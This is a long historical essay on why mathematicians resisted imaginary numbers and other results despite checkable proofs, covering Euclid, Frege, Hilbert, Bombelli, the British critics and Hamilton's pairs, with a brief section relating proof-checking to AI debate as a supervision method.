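# Mathematical results resisted despite checkable proofs, from non-Euclidean geometry to transfinite sets

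## What it means for a proof to be checkable

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from stated premises to a conclusion by agreed rules. It is checkable if it is finite and a reader can test each step against those premises and rules. Three bodies of mathematics are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that anyone able to follow such a proof has to accept the result. Imaginary numbers, which are multiples of the square root of −1, entered algebra in the sixteenth century, and some able mathematicians still rejected them at the end of the eighteenth. Non-Euclidean geometry, which drops Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, met decades of indifference and hostility in the nineteenth century, as did Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, in which some infinite collections are larger than others.

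Good examples support the common picture of a proof overcoming doubt. John Aubrey's short life of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, reprinted in MacTutor's *Hobbes Aubrey*, tells how Hobbes, aged forty, came upon a copy of Euclid lying open at the theorem of Pythagoras. Hobbes swore that it was impossible. He then read the proof and followed its references back through earlier propositions until he believed the theorem. Aubrey first met Hobbes some years later, so at best he heard the story from Hobbes himself. In the story, Hobbes has a low prior (the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the argument for it), and the proof changes his mind. But the proof rested on axioms that Hobbes was willing to accept, and a reader who did not accept them could have followed the same steps and remained unpersuaded.

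### A short proof, taken apart

Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime is short enough to examine in full. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. In the translation given in Clark University's *Proposition 20*, Euclid argues about three primes but intends the argument to cover any finite number. In modern notation, the proof is as follows.

1. Take any finite list of different primes and multiply them together. Call the product P.
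2. Add 1. The number P + 1 is larger than every prime on the list.
3. Either P + 1 is prime or it is not.
4. If it is prime, it is a prime missing from the list.
5. If it is not prime, some prime G divides it.
6. Suppose G were on the list. Then G would divide P. Since G also divides P + 1, it would divide the difference, which is 1, and no prime does.
7. So G is a prime missing from the list.

Multiplying the numbers in the list 2, 3, 5 and adding 1 gives 31, which is prime. The same calculation with 3, 5, 7 gives 106, or 2 × 53, and neither factor was on the list.

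The proof uses the definitions of "prime" and "divides". Its main premise, used in line 5, is that every number above 1 that is not prime has a prime divisor, which Euclid had proved earlier as proposition VII.31. Line 6 uses another premise, that whatever divides two numbers divides their difference. The rules are splitting into cases (line 3), rejecting a supposition because it leads to an absurdity (line 6), and passing from one arbitrary list to all lists. The conclusion, in Euclid's wording, is that primes "are more than any assigned multitude of prime numbers". In *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes*, the historian Reinhard Siegmund-Schultze points out that Euclid also uses an unstated premise, that a product of numbers above 1 is larger than each of them. Line 2 depends on this premise.

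### Four ways to refuse it

In this proof, P + 1 is not always prime. Multiplying successive primes from 2 and adding 1 gives a prime in the first five cases (3, 7, 31, 211, 2311), but the sixth gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Pointing this out is a step objection, a claim that some step does not follow by the agreed rules, and arithmetic settles it. But whether the step follows also depends on which premises are in force. Siegmund-Schultze quotes a 1908 textbook by the number theorist G. H. Hardy in which P + 1 "is therefore itself prime". Hardy was assuming for contradiction that the list contained every prime, and under that assumption the step is sound.

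It can take years for someone to find a valid objection to a step in a proof. In 1890 Percy Heawood found an error in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof had stood for eleven years, and, according to *Passages of Proof*, careful checking had not exposed the error. In *Ten Misconceptions about Mathematics and Its History*, the historian Michael Crowe cites a 1935 book that lists nearly 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians. A reader can therefore reasonably suspect an error somewhere in a long published proof.

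A reader who raises a premise objection accepts the steps of a proof but holds that a starting assumption is false or unsupported. Take Euclid's proof of VII.31, that every composite number has a prime divisor. A composite number has a smaller divisor, and if that divisor is not prime, it has a smaller one again. The chain has to end in a prime, because an endless series of ever smaller divisors is "impossible in numbers". Euclid gives no reason for this last claim. Fractions can keep shrinking forever, so the reader has to grant that whole numbers cannot. A reader who will not grant this can still accept a conditional theorem, a result of the form "if these premises hold, then this follows". Nobody seriously rejects the premise about whole numbers, but agreement on premises about parallel lines or infinite collections has been less simple.

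A rule objection is a complaint that the proof uses an illegitimate form of reasoning. The likely target here is the indirect argument in line 6. Siegmund-Schultze finds indirect steps inside Euclid's proof but classes the whole as "weakly constructive" because, although Euclid gives no formula for the new prime, anyone can find it by trying the possible divisors of P + 1 in turn. Many modern versions instead assume that there are finitely many primes and derive a contradiction. A reader who accepts only constructive proofs (existence proofs that give a method for producing the thing said to exist) can accept Euclid's version as it stands, but the contradiction alone shows them only that the assumption is false, without giving them a new prime.

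Writing down a disputed rule and getting the reader to agree to it does not answer a rule objection, because the reader must still be willing to apply the rule to the premises. Lewis Carroll showed this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue of 1895. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not grant that the sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant also that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise but still declines the conclusion, since nothing yet obliges anyone to draw it from the three premises. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and months later there are a thousand and one.

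The remaining objection, the meaning objection, is that the terms refer to nothing or that the conclusion does not mean what it appears to mean. Textbooks usually report Euclid's result as "there are infinitely many primes", but Euclid proved that any finite list of primes leaves one out. Siegmund-Schultze treats these as different claims and notes that getting from Euclid's claim to the modern one takes a further, though very easy, argument. A reader might accept all seven lines of the proof and still deny that the primes form a completed infinity, an infinite collection treated as a finished whole rather than a process that can always continue. It is doubtful that Euclid had any such scruple. The mathematician André Weil, whom Siegmund-Schultze quotes, observed that Euclid elsewhere speaks quite freely of infinitely many lines.

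Checking a proof line by line settles only step objections. It can confirm that VII.31 is among the premises and that line 6 follows a permitted pattern, but not that the premise is true, that the pattern should be permitted, or that "infinitely many" means what the reader takes it to mean. A proof checker, a program such as Lean that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, has the same limit. A step objection can also turn into an objection to a premise. Crowe recalls that Euclid's geometry lacks several postulates that many of its proofs need, a defect that largely escaped notice for over two thousand years. The step objection is correct against Euclid's text, but once somebody supplies the missing postulate, the gap closes and the reader has to decide whether to believe the postulate.

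### Validity, truth and consistency

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All primes are odd; 2 is prime; so 2 is odd" is valid even though its first premise and its conclusion are false. A set of premises is consistent if no contradiction can be proved from it. Any set of true premises is consistent, but a consistent set can include false ones.

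One derivation of a contradiction is enough to show that a theory is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent means ruling out a contradiction in infinitely many possible derivations. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. One of these laws implied that for every concept there is a class of the things that fall under it. On June 16, 1902, with the second volume in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* traces the contradiction to Frege's fifth basic law. Frege replied that the discovery had "shaken the basis on which I intended to build arithmetic", as quoted in MacTutor's *16th June*. He had derived theorems from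 his laws for years without finding the contradiction. Deriving them correctly did not make them reliable, because by the usual rules of logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that 1 = 2.

Searching longer for a contradiction cannot show that a theory is consistent. A program that works through all derivations in turn will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one, but if there is none, it will run forever without ever ruling one out. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide whether any given set of axioms is consistent. Walter Dean (2020), in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, draws on this work to argue that demonstrating consistency is, in a precise sense, as hard a problem as it can be.

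Mathematicians can often prove relative consistency, which means that one theory contains no contradiction provided another contains none. The method, called interpretation, is to read the terms of a doubted theory as objects of a trusted one. David Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* (1899) contains the classic example. Hilbert read "point" as a pair of numbers (x, y), "line" as an equation ux + vy + w = 0, and "lies on" as the statement that the pair satisfies the equation. Each axiom of geometry then becomes a provable statement about numbers. Any contradiction derived from the axioms would translate, step by step, into a contradiction about numbers, so the geometry is consistent if the arithmetic is.

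Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, never accepted these proofs, and his objection was about meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* explains, he thought axioms were thoughts about points and lines, not sentences that could be reinterpreted. In his view, Hilbert was discussing different thoughts when he changed what the words stood for, and the consistency of those thoughts showed little about the originals.

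### What accepting a result can mean

Accepting a result can mean granting that it follows from its premises, believing it is true, believing that the things it mentions exist, or merely using it. A person can do one of these without the others. For example, someone who rejects a premise can grant that the theorem follows from it without believing the theorem. Belief can also come before proof. Crowe suggests that Euclid was sure of the Pythagorean theorem, which the Babylonians had known some fifteen centuries earlier, before he built the chain of propositions leading up to it.

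Hilbert and Frege disagreed about whether consistency proves existence. Hilbert wrote to Frege that if axioms do not contradict one another, then they are true and the things they define exist: "This is for me the criterion of truth and existence." Frege answered with three statements: A is an intelligent being, A is omnipresent, A is omnipotent. These may be consistent, but no one would take that as proof that such a being exists. A consistency proof would therefore settle for Hilbert whether a doubtful mathematical object exists, while Frege would consider the question still almost entirely open.

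Using a mathematical object requires less than any of this. Crowe reports that John Napier called the imaginary numbers "nonsense", Christiaan Huygens called them "incomprehensible", and Leonhard Euler called them "impossible". Most of those who coined such names kept calculating with the numbers.

Belief in a proof depends partly on other people. David Hume remarked in 1739, in a passage Crowe quotes, that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof rises with each rereading, rises more with the approval of friends, and is complete only when the learned world agrees. *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) describes something similar today. For very sophisticated advances, mathematicians accept a proof when experts can appreciate its overall strategy and a specialist in each technique can verify the part that uses it, so hardly anyone has checked the whole proof.

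### Mathematics beyond deduction

Crowe gives one reason why checking a proof leaves so much unsettled. The first of the ten misconceptions he lists is that the method of mathematics is deduction. He counters it with an argument from the philosopher Carl Hempel. From any true statement p one can validly deduce "p or q" for every q, so a machine given Euclid's axioms could produce true statements forever without reaching a worthwhile theorem. Mathematicians can use rules of inference to test an argument, but not to find one or to choose its axioms. According to Crowe, they have often chosen axioms much as physicists choose hypotheses, by looking at the consequences. He counts the calculus, complex numbers (sums of ordinary and imaginary numbers) and non-Euclidean geometry among the systems that were accepted because of their results.

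The same goes for apparent refutations. Opponents of complex numbers objected that imaginary numbers break the rules that every number is greater than, less than or equal to zero, and that squares are never negative. Mathematicians eventually kept the numbers and stopped claiming that the rules hold for all numbers, though no deduction had forced that choice.

Crowe calls his own evidence "scarcely adequate", and Frege's experience shows that good results don't guarantee freedom from contradiction. Crowe also attributes part of the resistance to complex numbers and transfinite numbers (Cantor's infinite ones) to a lack of historical sense, saying that opponents did not see that foundations can change. This explanation seems a little hasty, because a person may know that foundations change and still want a reason to change them now.

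### The connection with AI debate

*Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes a contest in which a prover presents a proof and a sceptic asks searching but fair questions until the proof is either generally accepted or found to be unsound. Debate, a method of supervising AI, is a related contest in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, could not have answered the question alone. The debaters therefore break the hard claim into smaller ones and pursue the part they disagree about until they reach a leaf claim, which is small enough for the judge to decide directly.

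The method therefore relies on a judge to do roughly what Hobbes did with Euclid: trace the argument back to pieces that can be checked, then accept what follows from them, even if it looked impossible at first. The mathematicians and philosophers who rejected imaginary numbers, non-Euclidean geometry and infinite sets were much better at checking small steps than most judges will be. Their reasons for refusing help show how far a supervisor of AI can rely on this kind of step-by-step persuasion.

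## Imaginary numbers: correct results from undefined objects

In Aubrey's story, Hobbes doubted a theorem until he read its proof. Sixteenth-century algebraists sometimes had the opposite difficulty, because they could quickly confirm an answer but had reached it using expressions that stood for nothing they knew.

Gerolamo Cardano used square roots of negative numbers in his 1545 algebra book, *Ars Magna*. In a passage translated in *On the history of negative and complex numbers' interpretation* (Sinkevich, 2020), he asks for two parts of 10 whose product is 40. He says that this is plainly impossible, and for ordinary numbers it is, since two parts of 10 have a product of at most 25. He follows the usual procedure anyway. Half of 10 is 5, the square of 5 is 25, and 25 less 40 is −15, so the parts are 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. They add up to 10, and their product is 25 − (−15), or 40. *Complex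 numbers from 1600 to 1840* (Willment, 1985) reports that Cardano wrote of "mental tortures" and judged such a solution "as refined as it is useless".

The verdict was fair for this problem, because nobody can cut a ten-foot plank into those two parts. The roots only confirm that the division is impossible.

### An ordinary answer by an impossible route

The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has an ordinary solution, x = 4, because 64 = 60 + 4. Cardano's method for cubic equations finds this solution as follows, in modern notation.

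1. Look for x as a sum, u + v. Cubing the sum gives x³ = 3uv·x + (u³ + v³).
2. This matches the equation if 3uv = 15 and u³ + v³ = 4. So uv = 5, and u³ times v³ is 125.
3. Now u³ and v³ are two parts of 4 whose product is 125. The procedure used for the parts of 10 gives 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121.
4. So x is the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121.

Rafael Bombelli, a hydraulic engineer, gave rules for calculating with such expressions in his *Algebra* of 1572. The cube roots needed here are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. Squaring the first gives 4 + 4√−1 − 1 = 3 + 4√−1. Multiplying by 2 + √−1 again gives 6 + 3√−1 + 8√−1 − 4 = 2 + 11√−1. Since 11√−1 is √−121, the cube is therefore the number in line 4. The second root can be checked in the same way. Adding the two roots cancels the imaginary parts and leaves 4.

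Krasnok (2026), in *From False Roots to Phasors*, credits Bombelli with making imaginary numbers calculable without settling what they were. According to Willment, Bombelli called them "useless" and "sophistic" even though he handled them correctly.

Substituting 4 into the equation proves that 4 is a root without using imaginary numbers. The longer route proves that if there are quantities with negative squares that obey the usual laws of arithmetic, then the sum in line 4 solves the equation. A sixteenth-century reader could accept both results and still deny that such quantities exist.

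The formula also doesn't really find the root. Suppose the first cube root is p + q√−1 and the second is p − q√−1. Their product must be 5, so p² + q² = 5. The real part of the first one's cube must be 2, so p³ − 3pq² = 2. Replacing q² with 5 − p² gives 4p³ − 15p = 2, and writing x for 2p turns this back into x³ = 15x + 4. Extracting the cube root by algebra therefore requires solving the original equation first. Hitchcock recounts in *Breaking News, November 1813* that Abraham de Moivre made this complaint in about 1738 and used a table of sines instead.

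### Familiar rules that failed

Bombelli's calculation came out right because he used the right rules, but mathematicians had no general way of telling which rules those were. For positive numbers, √a · √b = √(ab). Applied to √−1 · √−1, this rule gives √((−1)(−1)) = √1 = 1, but by the definition of a square root, the product is −1. Extending all the familiar rules to the new quantities therefore lets one prove that 1 = −1. Willment infers that something in Euler's *Algebra* misled Charles Hutton into leaving complex numbers out of an otherwise comprehensive textbook.

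Mathematicians also did not know whether algebra would keep producing new kinds of impossible quantity. In 1702 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz factorised x⁴ + a⁴ and obtained expressions containing the square root of √−1. Sinkevich reports that Leibniz took this for an imaginary number of a different kind. This root is (1 + √−1)/√2, because the square of 1 + √−1 is 2√−1. Leibniz, who did not oppose imaginary numbers, described the imaginary root as "an amphibian between being and non-being".

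Leibniz then disagreed with Johann Bernoulli about the logarithms of negative numbers. The logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns a fixed base, here e (about 2.718), into that number. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and (−1)(−1) = 1, so twice the logarithm of −1 should be the logarithm of 1, which is 0, making the logarithm of −1 also 0. But e⁰ is 1, not −1, and no real (ordinary) power of e is negative. According to Sinkevich, by 1712 Bernoulli was maintaining that negative numbers have real logarithms, as Jean d'Alembert did later, while Leibniz held that these logarithms are imaginary.

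Leonhard Euler settled the matter in 1749 by showing that every number except zero has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2π√−1. Those of 1 are 0, ±2π√−1, ±4π√−1 and so on, and those of −1 are ±π√−1, ±3π√−1 and so on. Doubling π√−1 gives 2π√−1, which is a logarithm of 1, but not the 0 that Bernoulli's side expected. Leibniz was right that the logarithms of −1 are imaginary. The argument for zero fails because it assumes that 1 has only one logarithm, which is harmless as long as all the numbers are real. A cautious reader in 1712 had good reason to distrust the whole subject, since two of the best mathematicians in Europe could not agree on one of its simplest questions.

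### The British critics

In Britain the dispute began with negative numbers. According to Pycior (1982), in *Early Criticism of the Symbolical Approach to Algebra*, the usual definition of a negative number until the early nineteenth century was a quantity less than nothing. This definition is poor because no quantity can be smaller than none at all. Sinkevich mentions another old difficulty: −1 is to 1 as 1 is to −1, although the first ratio compares a smaller number with a larger one and the second compares a larger number with a smaller one. Anyone who rejected −1 for such reasons also had to reject its square root.

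Francis Maseres, a lawyer who had taken highest honours in mathematics at Cambridge, published a *Dissertation on the Use of the Negative Sign in Algebra* in 1758. He accepted the minus sign as an instruction to subtract one quantity from another, but thought it meant nothing when attached to a number standing alone. He therefore held that saying −5 times −5 is 25 was either a roundabout way of saying that 5 times 5 is 25 or "mere nonsense or unintelligible jargon". The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Maseres, Francis* (2008) attributes his position to "some quirk" and says that he probably could not understand this part of algebra. That seems unfair, because Maseres was objecting that negative numbers had no clear meaning, and the definition then in use gave him grounds for it. Rejecting them did make his algebra longer. Without negative numbers, a single type of equation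 splits into several cases, and his treatment of the basic rules and of quadratic and cubic equations fills three hundred large pages.

William Frend's *Principles of Algebra* (1796) made a similar case. Frend had come second in his year in mathematics at Cambridge, and the university banished him in 1793 for his religious and political views. Pycior connects his objection to negative numbers with his religious dissent. After becoming a Unitarian, Frend felt that religious authorities had duped him into believing in the Trinity, and he resolved to accept nothing else on trust. He therefore would not accept negative numbers just because Isaac Newton had used them. He held that mathematics reasons from clear and distinct ideas, and he could find no such idea of a number below zero.

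Another critic, John Playfair, argued in *On the Arithmetic of Impossible Quantities* (1778) that a geometer reasons about a line by drawing one, while an algebraist uses a symbol that does not resemble what it represents. The algebraist can therefore keep calculating even when the symbol no longer represents anything. Playfair thought the natural use of an imaginary root was to show that a problem's conditions conflict, as they do in Cardano's division of 10. But mathematicians also calculated with imaginary roots and got correct results. If the operations are unintelligible, he asked, "why are they not also useless?"

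His answer was that they trace an analogy between two curves. In modern notation, Euler's formulas for the circle are

- sin a = (e^(a√−1) − e^(−a√−1)) / 2√−1
- cos a = (e^(a√−1) + e^(−a√−1)) / 2

For a hyperbola, the corresponding lengths are S(a) = (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ)/2 and C(a) = (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)/2. Multiplying out S(a)·C(b) gives ½S(a + b) + ½S(a − b), using only real quantities. The same steps with √−1 inserted give sin a · cos b = ½ sin(a + b) + ½ sin(a − b), which is true of the circle. Playfair concluded that the imaginary calculation only points to a real proof about the hyperbola, and that mathematicians carry the result over to the circle by analogy.

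The analogy is imperfect, as Playfair knew. For instance, the product of two sines has the opposite sign to its counterpart on the hyperbola. He thought that mathematicians could determine all such exceptions exactly. He also claimed, too strongly, that imaginary expressions are useful only for properties that angles share with ratios (the quantities that logarithms measure). Multiplying 2 + √−1 by 3 + 2√−1 gives 4 + 7√−1, and the sums of the squares of their parts multiply in the same way: (2² + 1²)(3² + 2²) = 4² + 7², or 5 × 13 = 65. The same calculation shows that a sum of two squares times a sum of two squares is always a sum of two squares, a fact about whole numbers that involves neither the circle nor the hyperbola.

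### Woodhouse's argument from success

Robert Woodhouse, a fellow of Caius College, Cambridge, thought that Playfair had conceded too much. If mathematicians can find the limits of the analogy only by studying the circle and the hyperbola separately, they have to prove every result again, and the imaginary calculation is superfluous. Woodhouse's *On the Necessary Truth of Certain Conclusions* (1801) set out to show that the calculation was itself a proof. He began from the critics' admission that the results were always correct. If operations with any signs lead to just conclusions, he wrote, they "must be true by virtue of some principle or other". He inferred that a logic as sound as that of ordinary quantities governs these operations.

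An anonymous critic replied in the Edinburgh Review of January 1803. Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical's *Review of On the Necessary Truth of Certain Conclusions* attributes the piece to the mathematician James Ivory, while HET Website's *Articles in the Edinburgh Review* attributes it to Ivory and Henry Brougham. The reviewer granted that the success of imaginary numbers must have some explanation, but wrote that the inference that any method which always leads to true conclusions must rest on sound logic "cannot be admitted". As a second counterexample, the reviewer cited Leibniz's calculus, which the reviewer thought started from false suppositions and reached the truth because its own operations corrected them.

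The reviewer was right that past success does not prove a method sound. The rule √a · √b = √(ab) works for every pair of positive numbers. It also works when only one number is negative. For example, √4 · √−9 and √−36 both equal 6√−1. Someone could test thousands of such pairs without finding an error, yet the rule would still fail for √−1 · √−1. Similarly, Frege spent years deriving true arithmetic from laws that contradicted one another.

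Woodhouse's argument is stronger if "always" means every result the method could produce. A method that can never yield a false statement about ordinary numbers is at least consistent, but checking results one at a time cannot prove that a method has this property. The many correct answers made it likely that some sound principle lay behind imaginary numbers, and they were a good reason to look for one. The reviewer's second example is also less convincing now, because in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson gave Leibniz's infinitely small quantities a consistent interpretation.

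Woodhouse did propose a principle, which was to extend rules for real quantities by convention. He set the product of a + b√−1 and c + d√−1 equal to ac + ad√−1 + cb√−1 − bd, which he said was "not proved equivalent, but put so." In the same way, e^(x√−1) is shorthand for the series for eˣ with x√−1 substituted for x. From such conventions Woodhouse derived the formula for sin x · cos y without mentioning a hyperbola.

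The reviewer asked what these strings of characters denoted. He also objected to Woodhouse's equation x√−1 − x√−1 = 0, which he considered a disguised use of A − A = 0, a rule that makes sense only when A is a real number. Woodhouse's argument does have a gap, because freely chosen conventions can conflict and he gave no proof that his did not. The square-root rule also extends a rule for real quantities, and adding it to his list produces a contradiction.

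### Numbers as points in a plane

John Wallis came close to a geometric interpretation of imaginary numbers in 1685. Sinkevich reproduces Wallis's construction of a triangle from measurements that put one corner at a distance of √−81 along a base line. No point on the line fits these measurements, but Wallis found a suitable point above it, in the same plane. He did not provide a way of multiplying such points.

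Caspar Wessel, a surveyor working in Denmark, gave a geometric interpretation of imaginary numbers in a paper he read to the Royal Danish Academy in 1797. He treated numbers as line segments with both length and direction. He added two segments by placing the second at the end of the first, and multiplied them by multiplying their lengths and adding their angles, measured from the positive direction. A segment of length 1 at 90 degrees then has a square of length 1 at 180 degrees, which is −1. The segment therefore represents √−1, and multiplying by it is a quarter-turn.

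The plane also explains Bombelli's calculation. The number 2 + √−1 is the point two units along and one unit up. Its length is √5, and its angle is about 26.6 degrees. Cubing it triples the angle to about 79.7 degrees and cubes the length to about 11.18, which is the position of 2 + 11√−1. The mirror image of 2 + √−1 below the line is 2 − √−1. Adding the two cancels their vertical parts and gives 4, which is back on the line.

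Very few mathematicians read Wessel, who published in Danish and whose work had no French edition until 1897. Argand, a Parisian author about whom historians know almost nothing, had the same idea and distributed a few copies of an essay in 1806. He began with negative numbers, which can be possible or impossible depending on what one is measuring. In the translation quoted by The Net Advance of Physics, Argand observes that a series of weights cannot continue below zero, so a negative weight is imaginary, while a negative sum of money is a debt and therefore real.

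According to Hitchcock, Argand had shown the essay to the mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre, who described it in a letter to a colleague without naming its author. After the colleague died, his brother, Jacques-Frédéric Français, found the letter among his papers, developed the idea and published it in Joseph Gergonne's journal in 1813, asking the inventor to come forward, which Argand did. François-Joseph Servois then objected in the same journal that analogy was not enough to support such a doctrine, and that the geometry was a mask over algebraic forms that were simpler without it. He also corrected Argand's claim that √−1 raised to the power √−1 could not be written in the form a + b√−1. Euler had shown that it is a real number, about 0.208. Servois was content to calculate with imaginary numbers by the usual laws and saw no need for a geometric picture.

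Argand later gave what may be the first valid proof that every polynomial equation has a root among the complex numbers, in an 1815 paper available in English as Argand (2022). He assumed that the absolute value of a polynomial (its distance from zero in the plane) has a smallest value somewhere. If that value were not zero, a short step in a suitable direction would make it smaller, contradicting the assumption. This result answers Leibniz's worry, because it means that solving polynomial equations never requires a further kind of number.

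### Warren's replies

Most British mathematicians learned of the complex plane through John Warren, a Cambridge clergyman who published a treatise on it in 1828. His *Consideration of the Objections Raised against the Geometrical Representation* (1829) addressed three complaints.

The first objection was that imaginary roots only show that a problem is impossible. Warren answered that fractional and negative roots sometimes show this too. In one of his examples, the problem is to find how far a body must fall to match the speed of another body in a circular orbit, when the attracting force weakens with the nth power of distance. If n is greater than 3, no fall is long enough. For n = 5 the equation has only imaginary roots, but for n = 6 one of the roots is negative, which is just as useless as an answer. Nobody concluded from such cases that negative numbers do not exist. This is an effective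 reply to anyone who accepts negative numbers, but not to Frend, who rejected them.

The second complaint was that algebra has no necessary connection with geometry. Warren replied that imaginary roots lead to the circle even without a geometric construction. Using algebra alone, he expanded one value of 1ˣ as a series and found that it equals cos cx + √−1 sin cx, where c is the circumference of a circle of radius 1. At x = ¼ this gives √−1, which is a fourth root of 1. He added that treating a negative number as a line in the opposite direction had always been a hypothesis, accepted by mathematicians because its results were correct, and that his own hypotheses had the same standing. This resembles Woodhouse's argument from success, but Warren had also derived the common rules of algebra from definitions of sums and proportions of lines, so the rules no longer depended on a record of correct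 answers.

He replied to the third complaint, that the representation was a mere curiosity, by arguing that quantities so useful while nobody understood them would surely be more useful once people did. He also pointed out that his lines add in the same way as motions in mechanics.

Davies Gilbert, the President of the Royal Society, was not persuaded by the explanation in terms of lines. *On the Nature of Negative and of Imaginary Quantities*, his paper read to the Society in November 1830, called imaginary quantities "Creations merely of arbitrary definition". He thought that those who took √−1 to be the principle of perpendicularity had mistaken an incidental property for the essence. To him, one might as well call an ordinary square root the principle of obliqueness because it sometimes gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle. Like Servois, he rejected an explanation of imaginary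 numbers but continued to use them, and he praised them for extending the reach of analysis.

Carl Friedrich Gauss published his own account of the plane in 1831, and Krasnok credits him with giving the interpretation broad authority. The rules were those Wessel had stated more than thirty years earlier. For much of the delay, most mathematicians had never seen the proof, so they were not refusing it.

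### Hamilton's pairs

In 1835 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton gave an interpretation that needs no geometry. Hamilton regarded algebra as the science of time, as geometry is the science of space. *The Imaginary of algebra* traces this theory to Immanuel Kant and describes how hard Hamilton worked to find a meaning for √−1 within it. His definitions do not depend on the theory. A complex number is an ordered pair of real numbers, and the rules for combining pairs are

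- (a, b) + (c, d) = (a + c, b + d)
- (a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

Pairs of the form (a, 0) add and multiply just as the real numbers a do, so (4, 0) can replace 4. The pair (0, 1) replaces √−1. Each line of Bombelli's calculation then becomes a statement about real numbers.

| With √−1 | With pairs |
|---|---|
| √−1 · √−1 = −1 | (0, 1)(0, 1) = (−1, 0) |
| (2 + √−1)² = 3 + 4√−1 | (2, 1)(2, 1) = (3, 4) |
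| (3 + 4√−1)(2 + √−1) = 2 + 11√−1 | (3, 4)(2, 1) = (2, 11) |
| (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4 | (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (4, 0) |

The objection about meaning was that √−1 names nothing, but it now names the pair (0, 1). The statement "−1 has a square root" means that this pair, multiplied by itself under a stated rule, gives (−1, 0), which anyone can check. It no longer suggests that some undiscovered ordinary number has a negative square. The answer to the reviewer's question about x√−1 − x√−1 is (0, x) − (0, x) = (0, 0), which requires only subtraction of real numbers.

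The laws of arithmetic can also be proved. Exchanging the two pairs in a product gives (ca − db, da + cb), the same pair as before, so the order of multiplication does not matter. Division works because (a, b)(a, −b) = (a² + b², 0), and a² + b² is zero only when a and b are both zero. Any contradiction in the arithmetic of pairs would be a contradiction in the arithmetic of real numbers, so the construction proves relative consistency. Mathematicians later did the same for non-Euclidean geometry by interpreting it inside a disc.

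Pairs also show which familiar rules must be dropped, such as √a · √b = √(ab). If √ picks out one square root of every number, then √1 · √1 = √1 requires the root of 1 to be 1. But then √−1 · √−1 = √1 would require −1 = 1. No choice of roots satisfies the rule, so the paradox comes from keeping the rule, not from the new numbers.

The proof is only relative to the real numbers, which were not fully secure in 1835. Willment notes that mathematicians had no acceptable definition of the irrational numbers until the 1870s. Pairs also give √−1 a meaning, though not necessarily the one earlier algebraists were looking for. But neither Maseres in 1758 nor Frend in 1796 had rejected an argument of this kind, because nobody had yet offered one.

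### Those who remained unconvinced

Much of the resistance in the 1830s was to a different defence, the "symbolical algebra" that George Peacock proposed in his *Treatise on Algebra* of 1830. Peacock first laid down laws for combining symbols and interpreted the results afterwards. Augustus De Morgan, reviewing the book in 1835, said that at first sight it looked like "symbols bewitched, and running about the world in search of a meaning". He came to accept the approach, but by the 1840s he called it an art and reserved the word "science" for the part of algebra that gives symbols their meaning. William Whewell complained in 1835 about teaching mathematics from arbitrary definitions. Hamilton was also a critic and, according to Craig Fraser's review in MathSciNet, required the objects of algebra to exist in a meaningful sense.

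In 1837 Osborne Reynolds, a recent Cambridge graduate, published the most detailed attack, which Pycior summarises. Peacock had given rules for the multiplication sign without saying what multiplication was, and Reynolds replied that an operation nobody can define is not an operation. He had no objection to negative numbers, because he saw opposite directions and opposing forces everywhere in nature. Reynolds wanted meanings to be established before rules, and Hamilton's definitions meet that demand.

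Frend was harder to satisfy. In June 1836, aged nearly eighty, he wrote to De Morgan that "your figment" √−1 would keep its hold on mathematicians "not much longer than the Trinity does among theologians". He had come to expect that De Morgan's art would lead to valuable discoveries, much as craftsmen who knew no mechanics had built useful machines, but he wanted "certainty not uncertainty".

Another reason appears in a satirical play from the same years, probably by Frend, his daughter Sophia or both. In it De Morgan teaches twenty Cambridge students that the values of terms in algebra are entirely arbitrary and that the greater number may always be taken from the lesser. The students apply the second rule by taking themselves away to Cambridge. The joke raises a fair question: if algebraists may decree that −1 has a square root, why not decree that 1 equals 1,000? The second decree contradicts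 arithmetic, but Hamilton's pairs prove that the first does not.

By the time of Frend's letter, Warren's treatise, then eight years old, and Hamilton's pairs, in print for about a year, had both given √−1 a meaning. But both accounts depended on first giving negative numbers a meaning. Warren agreed that in arithmetic a negative quantity is "a mere absurdity", and represented it as a line in the opposite direction, while Hamilton built negative numbers from steps in time. Hamilton's rule makes the square of (0, 1) equal to (−1, 0), which was no clearer than √−1 to a reader who would not accept a reversed line or a backward step as a number.

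## Non-Euclidean geometry: valid deductions from a premise held to be false

Maseres and Frend complained that they could not tell what −5 or √−1 meant, but hardly anyone in the eighteenth century had trouble understanding what a straight line was. The dispute in geometry began with a premise that nearly everyone believed but nobody could prove, when mathematicians worked out what would follow if it were false.

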